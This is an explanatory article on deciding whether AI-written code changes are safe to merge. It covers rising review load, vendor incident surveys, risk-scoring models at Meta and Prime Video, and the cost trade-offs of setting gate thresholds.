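# Deciding whether AI-written code is safe to merge: risk scores, merge controls and independent verification

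## How a code change reaches production, and what AI-written code has altered

A software company keeps its code in a shared repository, and its engineers alter that code by proposing changes. A change is an edit submitted for approval as a single unit. GitHub, a widely used host for repositories, calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. Merging a change means adding it to the shared main version of the code, from which the company builds the software its users run. A change must first pass a gate, which is a rule that software enforces, such as requiring the tests to pass or another engineer to approve.

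Requiring another engineer's approval before a merge works only while engineers have time to read the changes. AI coding systems now produce changes faster than people can read them, so companies have begun to sort them into those that merge automatically, those that wait for a person to review them, and those that are blocked.

### One change, from proposal to revert

Suppose a payment service sends card charges to an outside processor. Occasionally the processor doesn't answer within two seconds, and the customer sees an error. An engineer asks an AI coding system to fix this, and it writes fifteen lines of code that wait briefly if no answer arrives and then resend the request, up to three times. The AI system is the generator of this change.

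Suppose the fifteen lines are faulty because the generator left out the identifier that both the original request and any repeat must carry for the processor to recognise the repeat. Sometimes the processor charges the card but its response is lost. Repeating the request then charges the customer twice.

The engineer submits the change. At Meta, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), the author of a change writes a description and a test plan, then requests review from one or more colleagues. Meanwhile, a server builds the program with the change included and runs the automated tests, a practice called continuous integration. A natural test for the retry rule uses a fake processor that fails to respond once and then responds. The new code passes this test, but the fake processor keeps no record of charges, so the test doesn't detect the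 double charge.

The change then goes to review, where a colleague reads the edited lines and comments on them, and the author revises until the colleague approves or the author gives up. A reviewer who has worked on payments may well ask what happens if the first request went through, but one with forty other changes waiting may see tidy code and a passing test and approve. A verifier is whatever judges a change, whether a test suite, a program that analyses code without running it, a language model or a person. A language model in that role is called a model reviewer.

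After approval, the change merges and the company releases it in stages. In a canary release, a small share of servers or users gets the new version first. Engineers watch logs and error rates, and gradually widen the release as long as nothing looks wrong. With the retry rule, error rates don't reveal the problem. They fall because the retries work, and complaints about double charges arrive days later.

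Engineers can then roll back, which restores the earlier running version, and submit a revert, a later change that undoes the merged one. The revert removes the fifteen lines but does not refund anyone. The failure counts as a production incident if the company records it as having affected users or the running service. The missing identifier is an escaped fault because it passed the gate and people found it only after the merge.

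A verifier's recall is the share of faulty changes it catches, and its precision is the share of its warnings that are right. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. If a company makes 10,000 changes a month and 20 of them (an invented figure) would cause an incident, the model flags 1,000 changes, including 12 of the 20 bad ones. The other eight go through. The model's recall is 60%, but its precision is 1.2% (12 out of 1,000), so the people who check the flagged changes will find nothing wrong with almost all of them. A company could instead flag every change, which is roughly what universal human review does, but catching the bad ones would then depend on how carefully people read 10,000 changes.

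### More changes than readers

At Meta, the amount of code to review has grown quickly. Adams and colleagues report that over one year, the number of significant lines of code per human-landed change ("landed" is Meta's word for merged) rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the rise in changes per developer to agentic AI, systems that carry out a coding task over many steps with little supervision. If both growth figures described the same set of changes, each developer would be submitting about three times as many lines as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Adams and colleagues work at Meta, and they present these numbers as the reason for building a system that merges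 low-risk changes without a person. Still, the numbers are counts from company records, which are better evidence than people's impressions of how busy they are.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures the same squeeze in more detail at a different company, a mid-sized business software firm. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged changes per engineer. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

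Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against the suspicion that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller changes. How much of the doubling AI caused is less certain. The main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the usage levels of April 2026. It is based on comparing the change in each developer's output after they began to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Other statistical methods give smaller effects. Reviewers have to handle the whole increase, whatever caused it.

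Total volume at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of people who reviewed grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company did not keep pace by reading faster:

| At the company that He and colleagues studied | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

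Approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all changes, so their number grew with the volume. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment. Reviewers' hours did not double, so the average change probably received less care, although an approval without a comment may still follow a careful reading.

The effect on quality is harder to read from the data. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although a footnote shows it falling from 91% to 85%, so the share of changes that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. They place little weight on the merge rate, because more lenient or more automated review changes what a merge means. Reverts are somewhat more informative. They fell slightly as a share of all changes, although the number per developer rose, because the number of changes grew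 faster. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after one of their AI-written changes merged. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems about right. But it doesn't show that AI-written changes were as safe as the others, because the revert measure counts how many changes were reverts without tracing which changes they undid. The researchers also note that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. For example, a double charge that an engineer repairs with a small follow-up three weeks later would appear in none of them.

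This company also had near-ideal conditions for AI coding, with unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories, and the study treats its estimates as an upper bound. Growth elsewhere is uneven. CircleCI (2026), which sells a service for building and testing code, counted nearly 28 million workflows (automated runs of build and test steps) in September 2025. Daily runs had grown by 59% on average in a year, but by only 4% for the median team and not measurably for the bottom quarter, so many companies may not have the problem yet.

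Review has also thinned in open-source projects, where strangers often propose changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written jointly by a person and an AI system close without explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code get these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members do. This difference between contributors is reversed for changes that people wrote alone. When AI-written code is reviewed, the review may take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes there took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, after adjustment for size, author and month.

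### Does AI-written code fail more often in production?

Companies that sell testing, delivery and monitoring software have repeatedly asked managers this question in 2026. Their figures are weaker than their alarming headlines suggest.

New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026) is based on a survey of 200 technology managers in the United States who have a say in software purchases. Hanover Research ran the survey for New Relic, which sells monitoring. Of these managers, 78% said that production incidents had increased over the past twelve months, a figure that covers all incidents, whatever code caused them. Separately, 82% had met at least one "challenge" from AI-generated code in six months. The report elsewhere describes the same 82% as having had a production failure, but the listed challenges include compliance and governance issues, which can arise while the service runs normally.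 The report also states that AI-generated code introduces roughly 1.7 times more critical runtime issues, but the survey did not measure this, and the report links to one by a different company, CodeRabbit, for the figure. Help Net Security's coverage of the survey, *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, gave the figure as "close to twice as many" and credited it to New Relic's own study.

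CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools, had the agency TrendCandy survey 213 enterprise technology leaders, with a stated margin of error of 8 points either way. CloudBees describes the 81% result in three ways. The headline of *81% of Enterprise Technology Leaders Report Production Failures from AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives it as the share reporting production failures, but the text below gives it as the share reporting an increase in "production issues attributable to AI-generated code". The web page for *The State of Code Abundance 2026* (2026) gives it as the share reporting an increase in production incidents. Failures, issues and incidents are different events, and reporting an increase in any of them is different from reporting that one occurred.

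A survey by TestMu AI, which sells testing tools, is often cited alongside incident figures. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports, without giving a sample size, that 81% of teams had merged AI-generated code they did not fully understand and only 41% ran automated checks on such code before merging it. These habits are worrying, but the figures don't measure how often the code fails. Tricentis, another testing company, surveyed 2,501 people in six countries, and IT Brief UK reports that 60% of organisations release untested code, down from 63% the year before. Thirty per cent of respondents gave the volume of AI-generated code as a reason, but the practice plainly has other causes, since it did not become more common.

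Another vendor, Flux, got a more mixed result when it asked engineering leaders and practitioners whether AI makes code buggier. About a third said it led to more issues, about a third said fewer, and the rest saw no real change, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams*. The article gives no sample size here either.

None of these figures is adjusted for the number of changes made, which is a more serious problem than the commercial interest behind them. Suppose that one change in 500 causes an incident, whoever wrote it, and that a company's volume of changes triples, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Incidents would triple too. Managers there would truthfully report that incidents rose as AI-written code arrived, although no single change had become riskier. Tracing incidents to AI-written code can mislead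 in a similar way. By the end of that study, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written, so a manager there would nearly always trace an incident to AI-written code, even if that code were safer than average.

The most suitable measure would be incidents per merged change, counted separately for AI-written and other changes and adjusted for size and for the part of the system each change touches. *The visibility gap that's smuggling risk into AI code* (TechRadar, 2026), by a vice president at CloudBees, cites a June study that comes close to this measure. It found that the same volume of changes produced more than three times as many incidents as before AI tools came in. The finding would be important if it held up, but the article does not name the study, so readers cannot check what counted as an incident or which companies were included.

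DORA, Google Cloud's long-running research programme on software delivery, uses a large survey and a statistical model. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) drew on responses from June and July 2025, and the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes its finding that AI adoption is "associated with increasing instability" in software delivery. The same respondents reported greater personal effectiveness and better organisational performance. These results are self-reported, and the link between AI adoption and instability is a correlation. DORA's 2026 report covers return on investment. *「生成AIは失敗だった?」 コーディング/開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, relays three reasons from that report for an early dip in productivity: people need time to learn the tools, they must check far more generated code, and testing and change approval become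 bottlenecks. The article contains no incident figures.

Academic findings on AI-written code are mixed, and the ones described here concern code quality rather than production incidents. In their survey of the research, He and colleagues cite findings that AI-generated code adds technical debt and that developers rewrite agent-written code more often. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later worked on AI-assisted code found it no harder to maintain.

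So it remains unproven whether an AI-written change is more likely to fail than a comparable human one or just as safe. Better company records would be of limited help. Adams and colleagues point out that engineers fix some regressions without declaring an incident, that they revert some changes only as a precaution, and that when several changes merge close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused the problem. Developers also use AI help in changes that are recorded as human. There is much stronger evidence that the volume of changes has grown and that human review has become thinner, and these are reason enough to rebuild merge controls even if the failure rate per change has stayed the same.

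Whoever builds that gate has to decide how risky each change is, who or what has checked it, and who can overrule the result. Knowing that AI wrote the retry rule doesn't settle any of these questions. The rule is only fifteen lines long, but it is risky because it charges people's cards. It had formally been checked twice, by a test against a fake payment processor and by a reviewer who approved it without comment, but neither check covered the double charge. On the question of overruling, the CloudBees vice president reports that 93% of the leaders in his company's survey have a formal process for reviewing and releasing AI-generated code, but only 56% say their organisations always enforce it.

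## Scoring how likely a change is to cause an incident

A gate that treats some changes more strictly than others usually relies on a risk score, a number that ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident. Companies build the score from records of which past changes caused problems.

Researchers were scoring the risk of software changes decades before AI coding. *Predicting risk of software changes* (Mockus and Weiss, 2000) modelled the probability that a modification request, which could bundle several changes, would cause a failure in the 5ESS, a network switch. The predictors were properties of the change itself, such as the number of lines added and deleted. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) scored individual changes. Researchers call this just-in-time defect prediction, because the warning comes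 when an engineer submits the change and still remembers the reasons for it.

Kamei and colleagues' measurements are now standard, according to *KG-Commit* (2026). They cover a change's size, its diffusion (how widely it spreads across the code), the history of the files and the developer's experience. The 2013 study also ranked changes by likely defects per unit of inspection effort. If a ranking ignores effort, reviewers can find many defects simply because they are reading the longest changes.

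### Building a score

Scoring risk starts with finding which past changes caused incidents. Open-source projects rarely keep incident records, so researchers usually infer the cause with SZZ, an algorithm from 2005. It takes a change that fixed a bug and traces the repaired lines back to the change that probably introduced the bug. These inferences can be poor. If an engineer fixes the retry rule from the payment example by only adding a line with the missing identifier, there is no old line to trace.

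*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) warns that the accuracy of such labels may be extremely low. At Meta, the company studied, engineers who resolve an incident must record what triggered it. If the trigger was a change, that change gets the label. Incidents caused by failed hardware or unexpected traffic are excluded.

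The model predicts from measurable properties called features. Each feature needs a usable value before the merge, when the gate has to act. Mockus and colleagues found that changes that took longer from creation to merge were riskier, but that duration keeps growing while a change waits. A score based on it would rise even if nobody touched the code. A score based on the number of reviewers would also rise as more people joined. The researchers suggest using expected final values instead of current values.

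A model then learns how much weight each feature deserves. Logistic regression, the simplest common choice, multiplies each feature *x* by a coefficient *b*, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability *p*:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the coefficients to the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A positive coefficient means the score rises with that feature if the others stay the same.

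The test data must come from a later period than the training data, because the gate will be used only on future changes. Graves, Karr and colleagues (2000) used only information available on 31 March 1994 to predict the faults that appeared over the following two years. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained on changes at Meta from January 2022 to early May 2023 and tested on changes from July to early October 2023. The training set had 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. The test set had 181,052, with 305 incidents.

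Finally, the model scores new changes, and the company ranks them and holds back the riskiest. The percentage to hold back, called the gated share, is a separate decision. Holding back a random 10% of changes would catch 10% of the incident-causing ones on average, so a score is useful only if its recall exceeds the gated share.

### Relaxing code freezes

Meta first used the score at large scale during code freezes, which are periods when a company stops or restricts merges, for example around the holiday shopping season, when traffic is heavy and few engineers are at work. A full freeze blocks harmless changes as well as dangerous ones, so Meta asked experts in each area to list risky file paths and restricted only the changes that touched them. In Mockus and colleagues' historical analysis, these lists held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38.5% of the incidents, which is only moderately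 better than chance.

The team then fitted a logistic regression to score files, using five features: whether an incident-causing change had touched the file before, how often the file had changed, whether it belonged to a group that provides critical services, its test coverage, and its length. At the same gated share as the experts' lists, this model caught 56% of incidents. A second regression scored the whole change, adding features such as the number of files, the author's experience and the length of the test plan, and caught 60.8%. The strongest feature by far was whether the change touched a file with a past incident. Below a gated share of about 20%, the file model did at least as well as the second model.

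When the two models held back the same share of changes as the experts' lists, they caught more of the bad ones. The odds of catching a bad change (the share caught divided by the share missed) were 38.5/61.5, or 0.63, for the experts' lists, 1.27 for the file model and 1.55 for the change model. Compared with the experts' lists, the models therefore had odds ratios of about 2 and 2.5. Mockus and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the models could "un-freeze 2 and 2.5 times more changes", but their own numbers don't support that wording, because the experts' lists already let 72.7% of changes merge and no model could let through twice as many.

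During three days of record traffic in July 2023, Meta used the file model to hold back 26% of changes. Engineers merged about a third of these anyway after giving an accepted reason, and Meta had no major incidents. In the winter 2023 freeze, with the change model in place, Meta held back 16% of changes. It merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, and incidents fell by 52%.

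Incidents per merged change therefore fell by about two-thirds, but the score probably accounts for only part of that. In the historical test, the change model missed 39% of incidents even when it gated 27.3% of changes. The winter gate held back far fewer changes, and the comparison year also had a freeze. Comparing two winters can't separate the score's effect from the effects of whatever else changed at Meta in between.

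Meta's blog post *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during a partner event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would previously have blocked. It describes the effect on production as minimal but gives no incident count. By then Meta had 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing tests and reviewers.

### Language models that read the change

A regression on counts and histories doesn't account for what an edit does. A change that only adds comments can't cause an incident, but the regression still raises its score if the file has a history of problems. Abreu and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could improve Meta's Diff Risk Score.

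The regression model in production used about a dozen features, including the lines changed relative to the file's size, the number of files, the number of people who had edited them, earlier incidents in the file or folder, the importance of the service, the complexity of the code, and the author's experience. The language models received only the change's title, its test plan (the commands the author ran to check it), and the edited code with filenames.

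The researchers thought that simply asking a language model for a risk number would be unreliable because the model might apply a different scale to each change. Instead, they fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further, on past changes that were each followed by a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. They calculate the score for a new change from the probabilities the model assigns to the two digits. Only 0.23% of the training changes had caused incidents, so the team resampled the training data to include five harmless changes for every harmful one, but left the test data unchanged.

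| Share of incidents caught at Meta (Abreu and colleagues) | 5% of changes held back | 10% held back | 50% held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B without fine-tuning | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B without fine-tuning | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
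| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Without fine-tuning on incidents, both large models did worse than the regression. For those versions, the team trained a separate small classifier on the model's internal representation of the change. The best-performing model, iDiffLlama, was the smaller of the two but had been trained on Meta's past changes as well as its code.

With 10% of changes gated, the best model caught about 129 of the 305 incidents and the regression caught about 85. With 50% gated, they caught about 270 and 258, so the best model's advantage nearly disappeared. At the 10% level, the best model gated some 18,100 changes, of which only about one in 140 would have caused an incident. Abreu (2024), in slides also titled *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, explained that the team optimised for recall rather than precision because incidents are so rare.

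The result held in a second organisation within Meta, whose changes were not in the training data. With 10% of changes gated, the language model caught 39.4% of 160 incidents there, against 26.3% for that organisation's own regression. This is good evidence that the method transfers between teams that share tools and an incident process, but much weaker evidence that it transfers to other companies. The researchers also added the language model's score to the regression as a feature, because file and author history remained useful, but they report no accuracy for the combination.

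### Scoring from the edit alone

Amazon's Prime Video freezes its code during live sport and wants to freeze less of it. Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026) built a model for this purpose in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*. They left out information about who wrote a change and the history of the files because they wanted to avoid judging developers by their records and needed a score that would work in new repositories with no history.

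The team's 28 features fall into three groups. The first describes the structure of the code in the affected files, including its length, nesting depth and cyclomatic complexity (a count of the separate paths through the code). The second measures the size of the edit. The third covers style violations and the type of change, such as a correction or an adaptation. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 extracted the structure and size figures, so the team didn't have to maintain a separate program for each programming language. On 60 samples, its values had a correlation of 0.73 with those from conventional scripts, which made them usable but far from exact. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, then turned the features into a score.

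Kurup and colleagues report their main results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On Prime Video's data, precision was 0.926, recall 0.788 and F1 0.846. On ApacheJIT, a public dataset of changes to Apache open-source projects, the values were 0.689, 0.875 and 0.771. The paper's headline figures of 0.83 for recall and 0.81 for F1 are averages of the two datasets. Language models that judged the changes directly did far worse. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six worked examples, reached an F1 of 0.261 on Prime Video's data because most of its warnings were wrong. Sonnet 4.5 beat Sonnet 3.7, so later models may narrow the gap.

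Prime Video's model scored much better than Meta's, but on a very different test. The precision and recall of Prime Video's model imply that it would catch 79% of the risky changes while flagging about 4% of all changes, whereas Meta's best model caught 26% when 5% of changes were gated. About 5% of the changes in Prime Video's data were risky, against 0.17% in Meta's test set, and a higher rate makes high precision much easier to reach. Prime Video's data also had only 149 risky changes, which came from the 40 software packages with the most incident-linked code reviews.

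A bigger concern is that Kurup and colleagues split their data at random. This means the model can train on a file's March and May changes and then be tested on its April change. A file's length and structure change little between edits, so the model may partly be identifying incident-prone files. The paper's discussion describes the Prime Video figures as results on held-out production data from 2024, but they match the figures from the random-split test. The researchers leave a time-ordered evaluation and a trial run during live events to future work.

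Kurup and colleagues also compared the groups of features. A model using only structural features reached an F1 of 0.809, while one using only the size of the edit reached 0.565. Removing the size features from the full model made almost no difference. They conclude that structural complexity, rather than the volume of change, drives the prediction.

The conclusion is plausible, but the structure group includes file length, and the experiment didn't separate length from the other structure features. At Meta, cyclomatic complexity and file length correlated at 0.96, and complexity added almost nothing to the change model. "Churn" was among that model's strongest features, but Mockus and colleagues define it in one place as the number of lines changed and in another as the total length of the modified files. If the model used the second definition, the two companies' results agree, and the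 size of the file matters more than the size of the edit.

### An open-source scorer

Teams that can't build their own system can start from DRS-OSS, an open-source tool (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025). When someone proposes a change on GitHub, the tool fetches the code and its description, scores them and posts a comment that labels the change risky or safe, with a confidence value. The tool uses a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters. The model's input also includes measurements like those of Kamei and colleagues, each converted into a word such as "low" or "very high". Training took about two weeks on one graphics processor, and a team can substitute its own data or model.

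Sayedsalehi and colleagues trained and tested their model on ApacheJIT, split by date. The model scores a faulty change above a clean one 89.5% of the time. Its F1 is 0.641, higher than that of the earlier models they list but well below the 0.771 that Kurup and colleagues report on a sample of the same dataset. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect a drop like this if the random split had inflated the Prime Video method's score.

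The paper also claims that the riskiest 5% of changes contain 31.5% of the faulty ones, and the riskiest 30% contain 86.4%. The 31.5% figure conflicts with the paper's other results. Its precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 19% of the test changes were faulty, so even a perfect ranking could put only 26% of the faulty changes in the top 5%. A team should measure recall on its own changes before relying on these figures. If it has incident records, it should also retrain the model, because the default version predicts bugs, and most bugs never become incidents. Sayedsalehi and colleagues add that Llama's original training data may have included the Apache code, which would make the test too easy.

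### A rename and a permission check

One AI-written change might rename a function throughout a codebase, altering 900 lines in 60 files. Another might edit four lines in a service that should open a document only if the user belongs to the workspace and the account is active. If the generator replaces "and" with "or" while tidying that code, suspended members can read everything in their old workspace, and any active user can read the documents in every other workspace.

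A small logistic model with invented coefficients illustrates the difference. In this model, z starts at −8 and increases by 0.5 times the natural logarithm of one plus the number of lines changed. It increases by a further 1.6 if any touched file has caused an incident before, and by 0.9 if any belongs to a critical service.

| Information in the invented model | Rename | Permission check |
|---|---|---|
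| Lines changed only | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| Lines changed, incident history and critical service | 11% | 0.9% |

On size alone, the rename looks about 13 times as risky as the permission check, which falls below Meta's average of roughly 0.2%. Adding history and importance to the score lifts the permission check well above that average, so a gate might now hold it back. But the rename's score also rises, because at least one of its 60 files probably has a past incident, and this makes the false alarm worse.

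Complexity measures don't help much here. Swapping "and" for "or" adds no paths, nesting or methods, so Prime Video's features would mostly reflect the surrounding file rather than the edit. A model that reads the code has a better chance with both changes, because the rename visibly replaces one name with another 900 times and the permission edit visibly weakens a condition. The published results for Meta's model don't break incidents down by type, so it is unknown whether the model catches faults like the one in the permission edit.

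The labels can also be wrong. A broken permission check doesn't cause an outage, so if nobody notices the exposed documents, the change is labeled safe in the next training set. A small edit isn't necessarily safe either. Zeller's lecture slides, *Learning from Mistakes*, cite a finding that 4% of one-line changes introduce new errors.

The rename is risky too, because it can break programs outside the repository that still use the old name. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) looked for such breaking changes in 7,191 agent-written proposals to Python projects. Potential breaks appeared in 3.45% of the changes that added new code, 6.72% of those that restructured existing code and 9.35% of routine chores. To judge whether a rename is safe, a reviewer needs to know who else uses the name, which the line count doesn't show.

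### Telling the engineer why

When the gate blocks a change, the engineer will want to know what to fix. Meta's review page gives reasons drawn from the features: the test plan is two characters long, the change is larger than 80% of others, or files in the same folder have caused incidents. Engineers can address some of these reasons without making the change safer, since padding the test plan may lower the score without fixing the fault.

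A language model's risk score comes without reasons. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the scores using the model's attention weights, which govern how strongly each piece of the input influences the model's next step. They added up the weights over each block of edited lines and highlighted the blocks with the highest totals. To check the highlights, they asked engineers to mark the lines that had caused real incidents at Meta. The top two blocks contained a marked line in 53.85% of cases and made up 26% of the changed lines on average.

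This is a modest success, and the test set was probably small. The paper doesn't give its size, but nearly all the coverage percentages are multiples of one twenty-sixth, which suggests a few dozen changes at most. The paper also compares the method only with no highlighting. A fairer baseline would highlight the two longest blocks, especially since the block score sums over up to 20 lines and so favours long blocks.

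When Meta showed engineers the highlights, 48 of the 55 responses were negative. Annoyed engineers may be more likely to leave feedback, but the complaints were specific. The tool highlighted test files, generated code and boilerplate. It could also highlight code that had lowered the risk score, since attention weights don't show whether a passage raised or lowered it. Liu and colleagues haven't yet measured whether highlighting helps anyone fix a fault or reduces incidents.

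### Where scores go wrong

Because incidents are rare, a score can rank changes well and still be a poor estimate of the probability of an incident. Abreu and colleagues trained on data in which one change in six was harmful, when the true rate was about one in 400. A score of 0.5 from such a model doesn't mean a 50% chance of an incident. It therefore makes more sense to gate changes by rank, or to check scores against observed incident rates before reading them as percentages.

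If the labels blame the wrong change for an incident, the model learns to score harmless changes as risky and faulty ones as safe. Security faults are particularly hard to label, and *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes reliable labels as a key challenge in predicting them. Labels also arrive late, so a change merged last week may count as safe only because its fault hasn't surfaced yet. Once a gate is in use, it also alters its own training data. If it stops a dangerous change, no incident follows, and the records used to train the next model may list that kind of change as harmless. Companies can limit this by marking held changes separately and recording what reviewers found in them.

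Leakage, the use of information that would not have existed at the moment of prediction, makes a score look better in testing than it will be in use. One source is splitting the data randomly into training and test sets. Another is a history feature, such as "this file has caused an incident", that counts the incident the model is supposed to predict. Mockus and colleagues avoided this by calculating each feature as it stood when the change merged. Test results also go out of date, even without leakage. *KG-Commit* cites 2018 research which found that the properties of fault-causing changes shift over time, so a score needs regular retraining.

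Some correlations would also mislead anyone who acted on them. In Meta's change model, more reviewers and higher test coverage were associated with higher risk. Mockus and colleagues think this is probably because engineers give extra scrutiny to code they already distrust, and some of it still fails. They refused to deploy a model that appeared to encourage fewer tests, and chose other features that predicted risk about as well.

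The privacy objection is that a score using features such as the author's experience also rates the person, so a newcomer may face more checks for the same edit. Kurup and colleagues avoid this by leaving out personal data, but they didn't measure how much accuracy they lost. The loss may be small, because in Meta's regression author features contributed almost nothing once the model had the other features. The files' incident history, which need not identify anyone, contributed most.

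### Scores trained on human-written changes

Most of the data behind these scores comes from changes that people wrote, but companies now apply the scores to changes that AI wrote. Adams and colleagues report that Meta uses the Diff Risk Score on AI-generated changes when deciding which may merge automatically. No published study appears to have tested whether a score trained on human-written changes correctly ranks AI-written ones by their risk of causing an incident. Kurup and colleagues say their features still apply because the features describe the code "regardless of authorship", but they present no test of this.

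Risk scores may be less reliable for AI-written code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that language models tend to write structurally simpler and more repetitive code, with its own typical defects, such as errors in assigning variables. If simple structure lowers a score, the score may understate the risk of AI-written code. Author experience becomes an ambiguous signal when an engineer submits code that an AI system wrote. Test plans also become less informative, because an AI system can produce a long one with almost no effort. For models that read the code, *ReDef* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether their gains in defect prediction come from understanding the edit or from superficial patterns in the text, which could easily differ in AI-written code.

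Comparing the failure rates of AI-written and human changes doesn't show whether a risk score ranks AI-written changes correctly. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to their sources and found slightly fewer bug-inducing changes among agent-written proposals than among human ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted changes by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32% less often than human changes in the same projects. Both studies use rough signs of failure rather than incidents, and people may give agents easier tasks. Even if the average failure rates were identical, a score could still rank the wrong AI-written changes as the riskiest.

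The nearest model built on AI-written changes predicts review effort rather than incidents. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used 33,707 agent-written proposals, and caught 69% of those needing the most review work by selecting 20% of the total. The faulty retry rule would have counted as low effort because a colleague approved it without comment. *AIDev* (2026), which describes a dataset of agent-written proposals, lists as an open question which of them reach production and stay there without a revert or urgent repair.

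A company with good incident records could test whether its existing risk model works as well on AI-written changes as on others. It would score both groups, gate the same share of each, and compare recall, the share of incident-causing changes that the model catches. At the incident rate in Meta's test data, it would need about 59,000 AI-written changes to collect 100 incidents. Few companies merge that many in a year, so most would have to count reverts and urgent fixes as well as incidents, which would make the labels less certain.

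## Setting the threshold: how many changes to hold back

A risk score only ranks changes, so a gate also needs a threshold above which it holds a change for further checking. Incidents are so rare that nearly all the changes above any practical threshold will be harmless. A company therefore has to decide how many harmless changes it is willing to check to find a harmful one.

Suppose engineers submit 10,000 changes a day, and 10 of them would cause an incident if they merged without further checking. Suppose also that the gate holds the riskiest 10% of changes and that this group contains 60% of the harmful ones, as in an example from Adams and colleagues. The gate then holds 1,000 changes to catch 6 harmful ones, a precision of 0.6%, and the 9,000 changes it releases still include the other 4.

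A better score would not raise the precision much, as this formula shows:

precision = base rate × recall / gated share

The base rate is the share of all changes that would cause an incident, here 0.1%. Even if a perfect score placed all 10 harmful changes among the 1,000 held back, precision would be only 1%. Precision depends on the base rate, so precision measured on one dataset is a poor guide to precision on another with a different base rate. When Sayedsalehi and colleagues tested their open-source scorer, about 19% of the changes were faulty and the riskiest 30% contained 86.4% of the faulty ones, so more than half of that group was faulty. With the same recall and a base rate of 0.1%, only about 0.3% of the group would be faulty.

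Recall of 60% is also optimistic. The best model that Abreu and colleagues tested at Meta caught 42.3% of incidents when gating 10% of changes. With that recall, about 6 harmful changes would be released here.

### Weighing the check against the incident

Checking 1,000 changes to catch 6 sounds wasteful, but it can pay if incidents are expensive. A company should hold a change when

p × d × L > c

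where *p* is the probability that the change would cause an incident, *d* is the chance that further checking finds the fault, *L* is the cost of the incident, and *c* is the cost of holding the change, including the delay. The break-even probability is therefore c / (d × L).

If a check costs $200 and finds half the faults, the break-even probability is 0.8% when an incident costs $50,000 and 0.4% when it costs $100,000. The held changes in the example have an average probability of 0.6%, between the two. Checking them costs $200,000 a day and catches three of the six faults, which prevents three incidents. The gate therefore loses $50,000 a day if incidents cost $50,000 each and gains $100,000 a day if they cost $100,000.

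Published recall figures leave out *d*. Abreu and colleagues count an incident as captured if the gate would have held the change that caused it, whether or not a reviewer would then have found the fault.

The average also hides differences among the held changes. The incident rates below follow from Abreu and colleagues' results for their best model:

| Changes at Meta, ranked by risk | Share of all incidents | Incident rate |
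|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 26.2% | 0.88% |
| Next 5% | 16.1% | 0.54% |
| Next 40% | 46.2% | 0.19% |
| Safest 50% | 11.5% | 0.04% |

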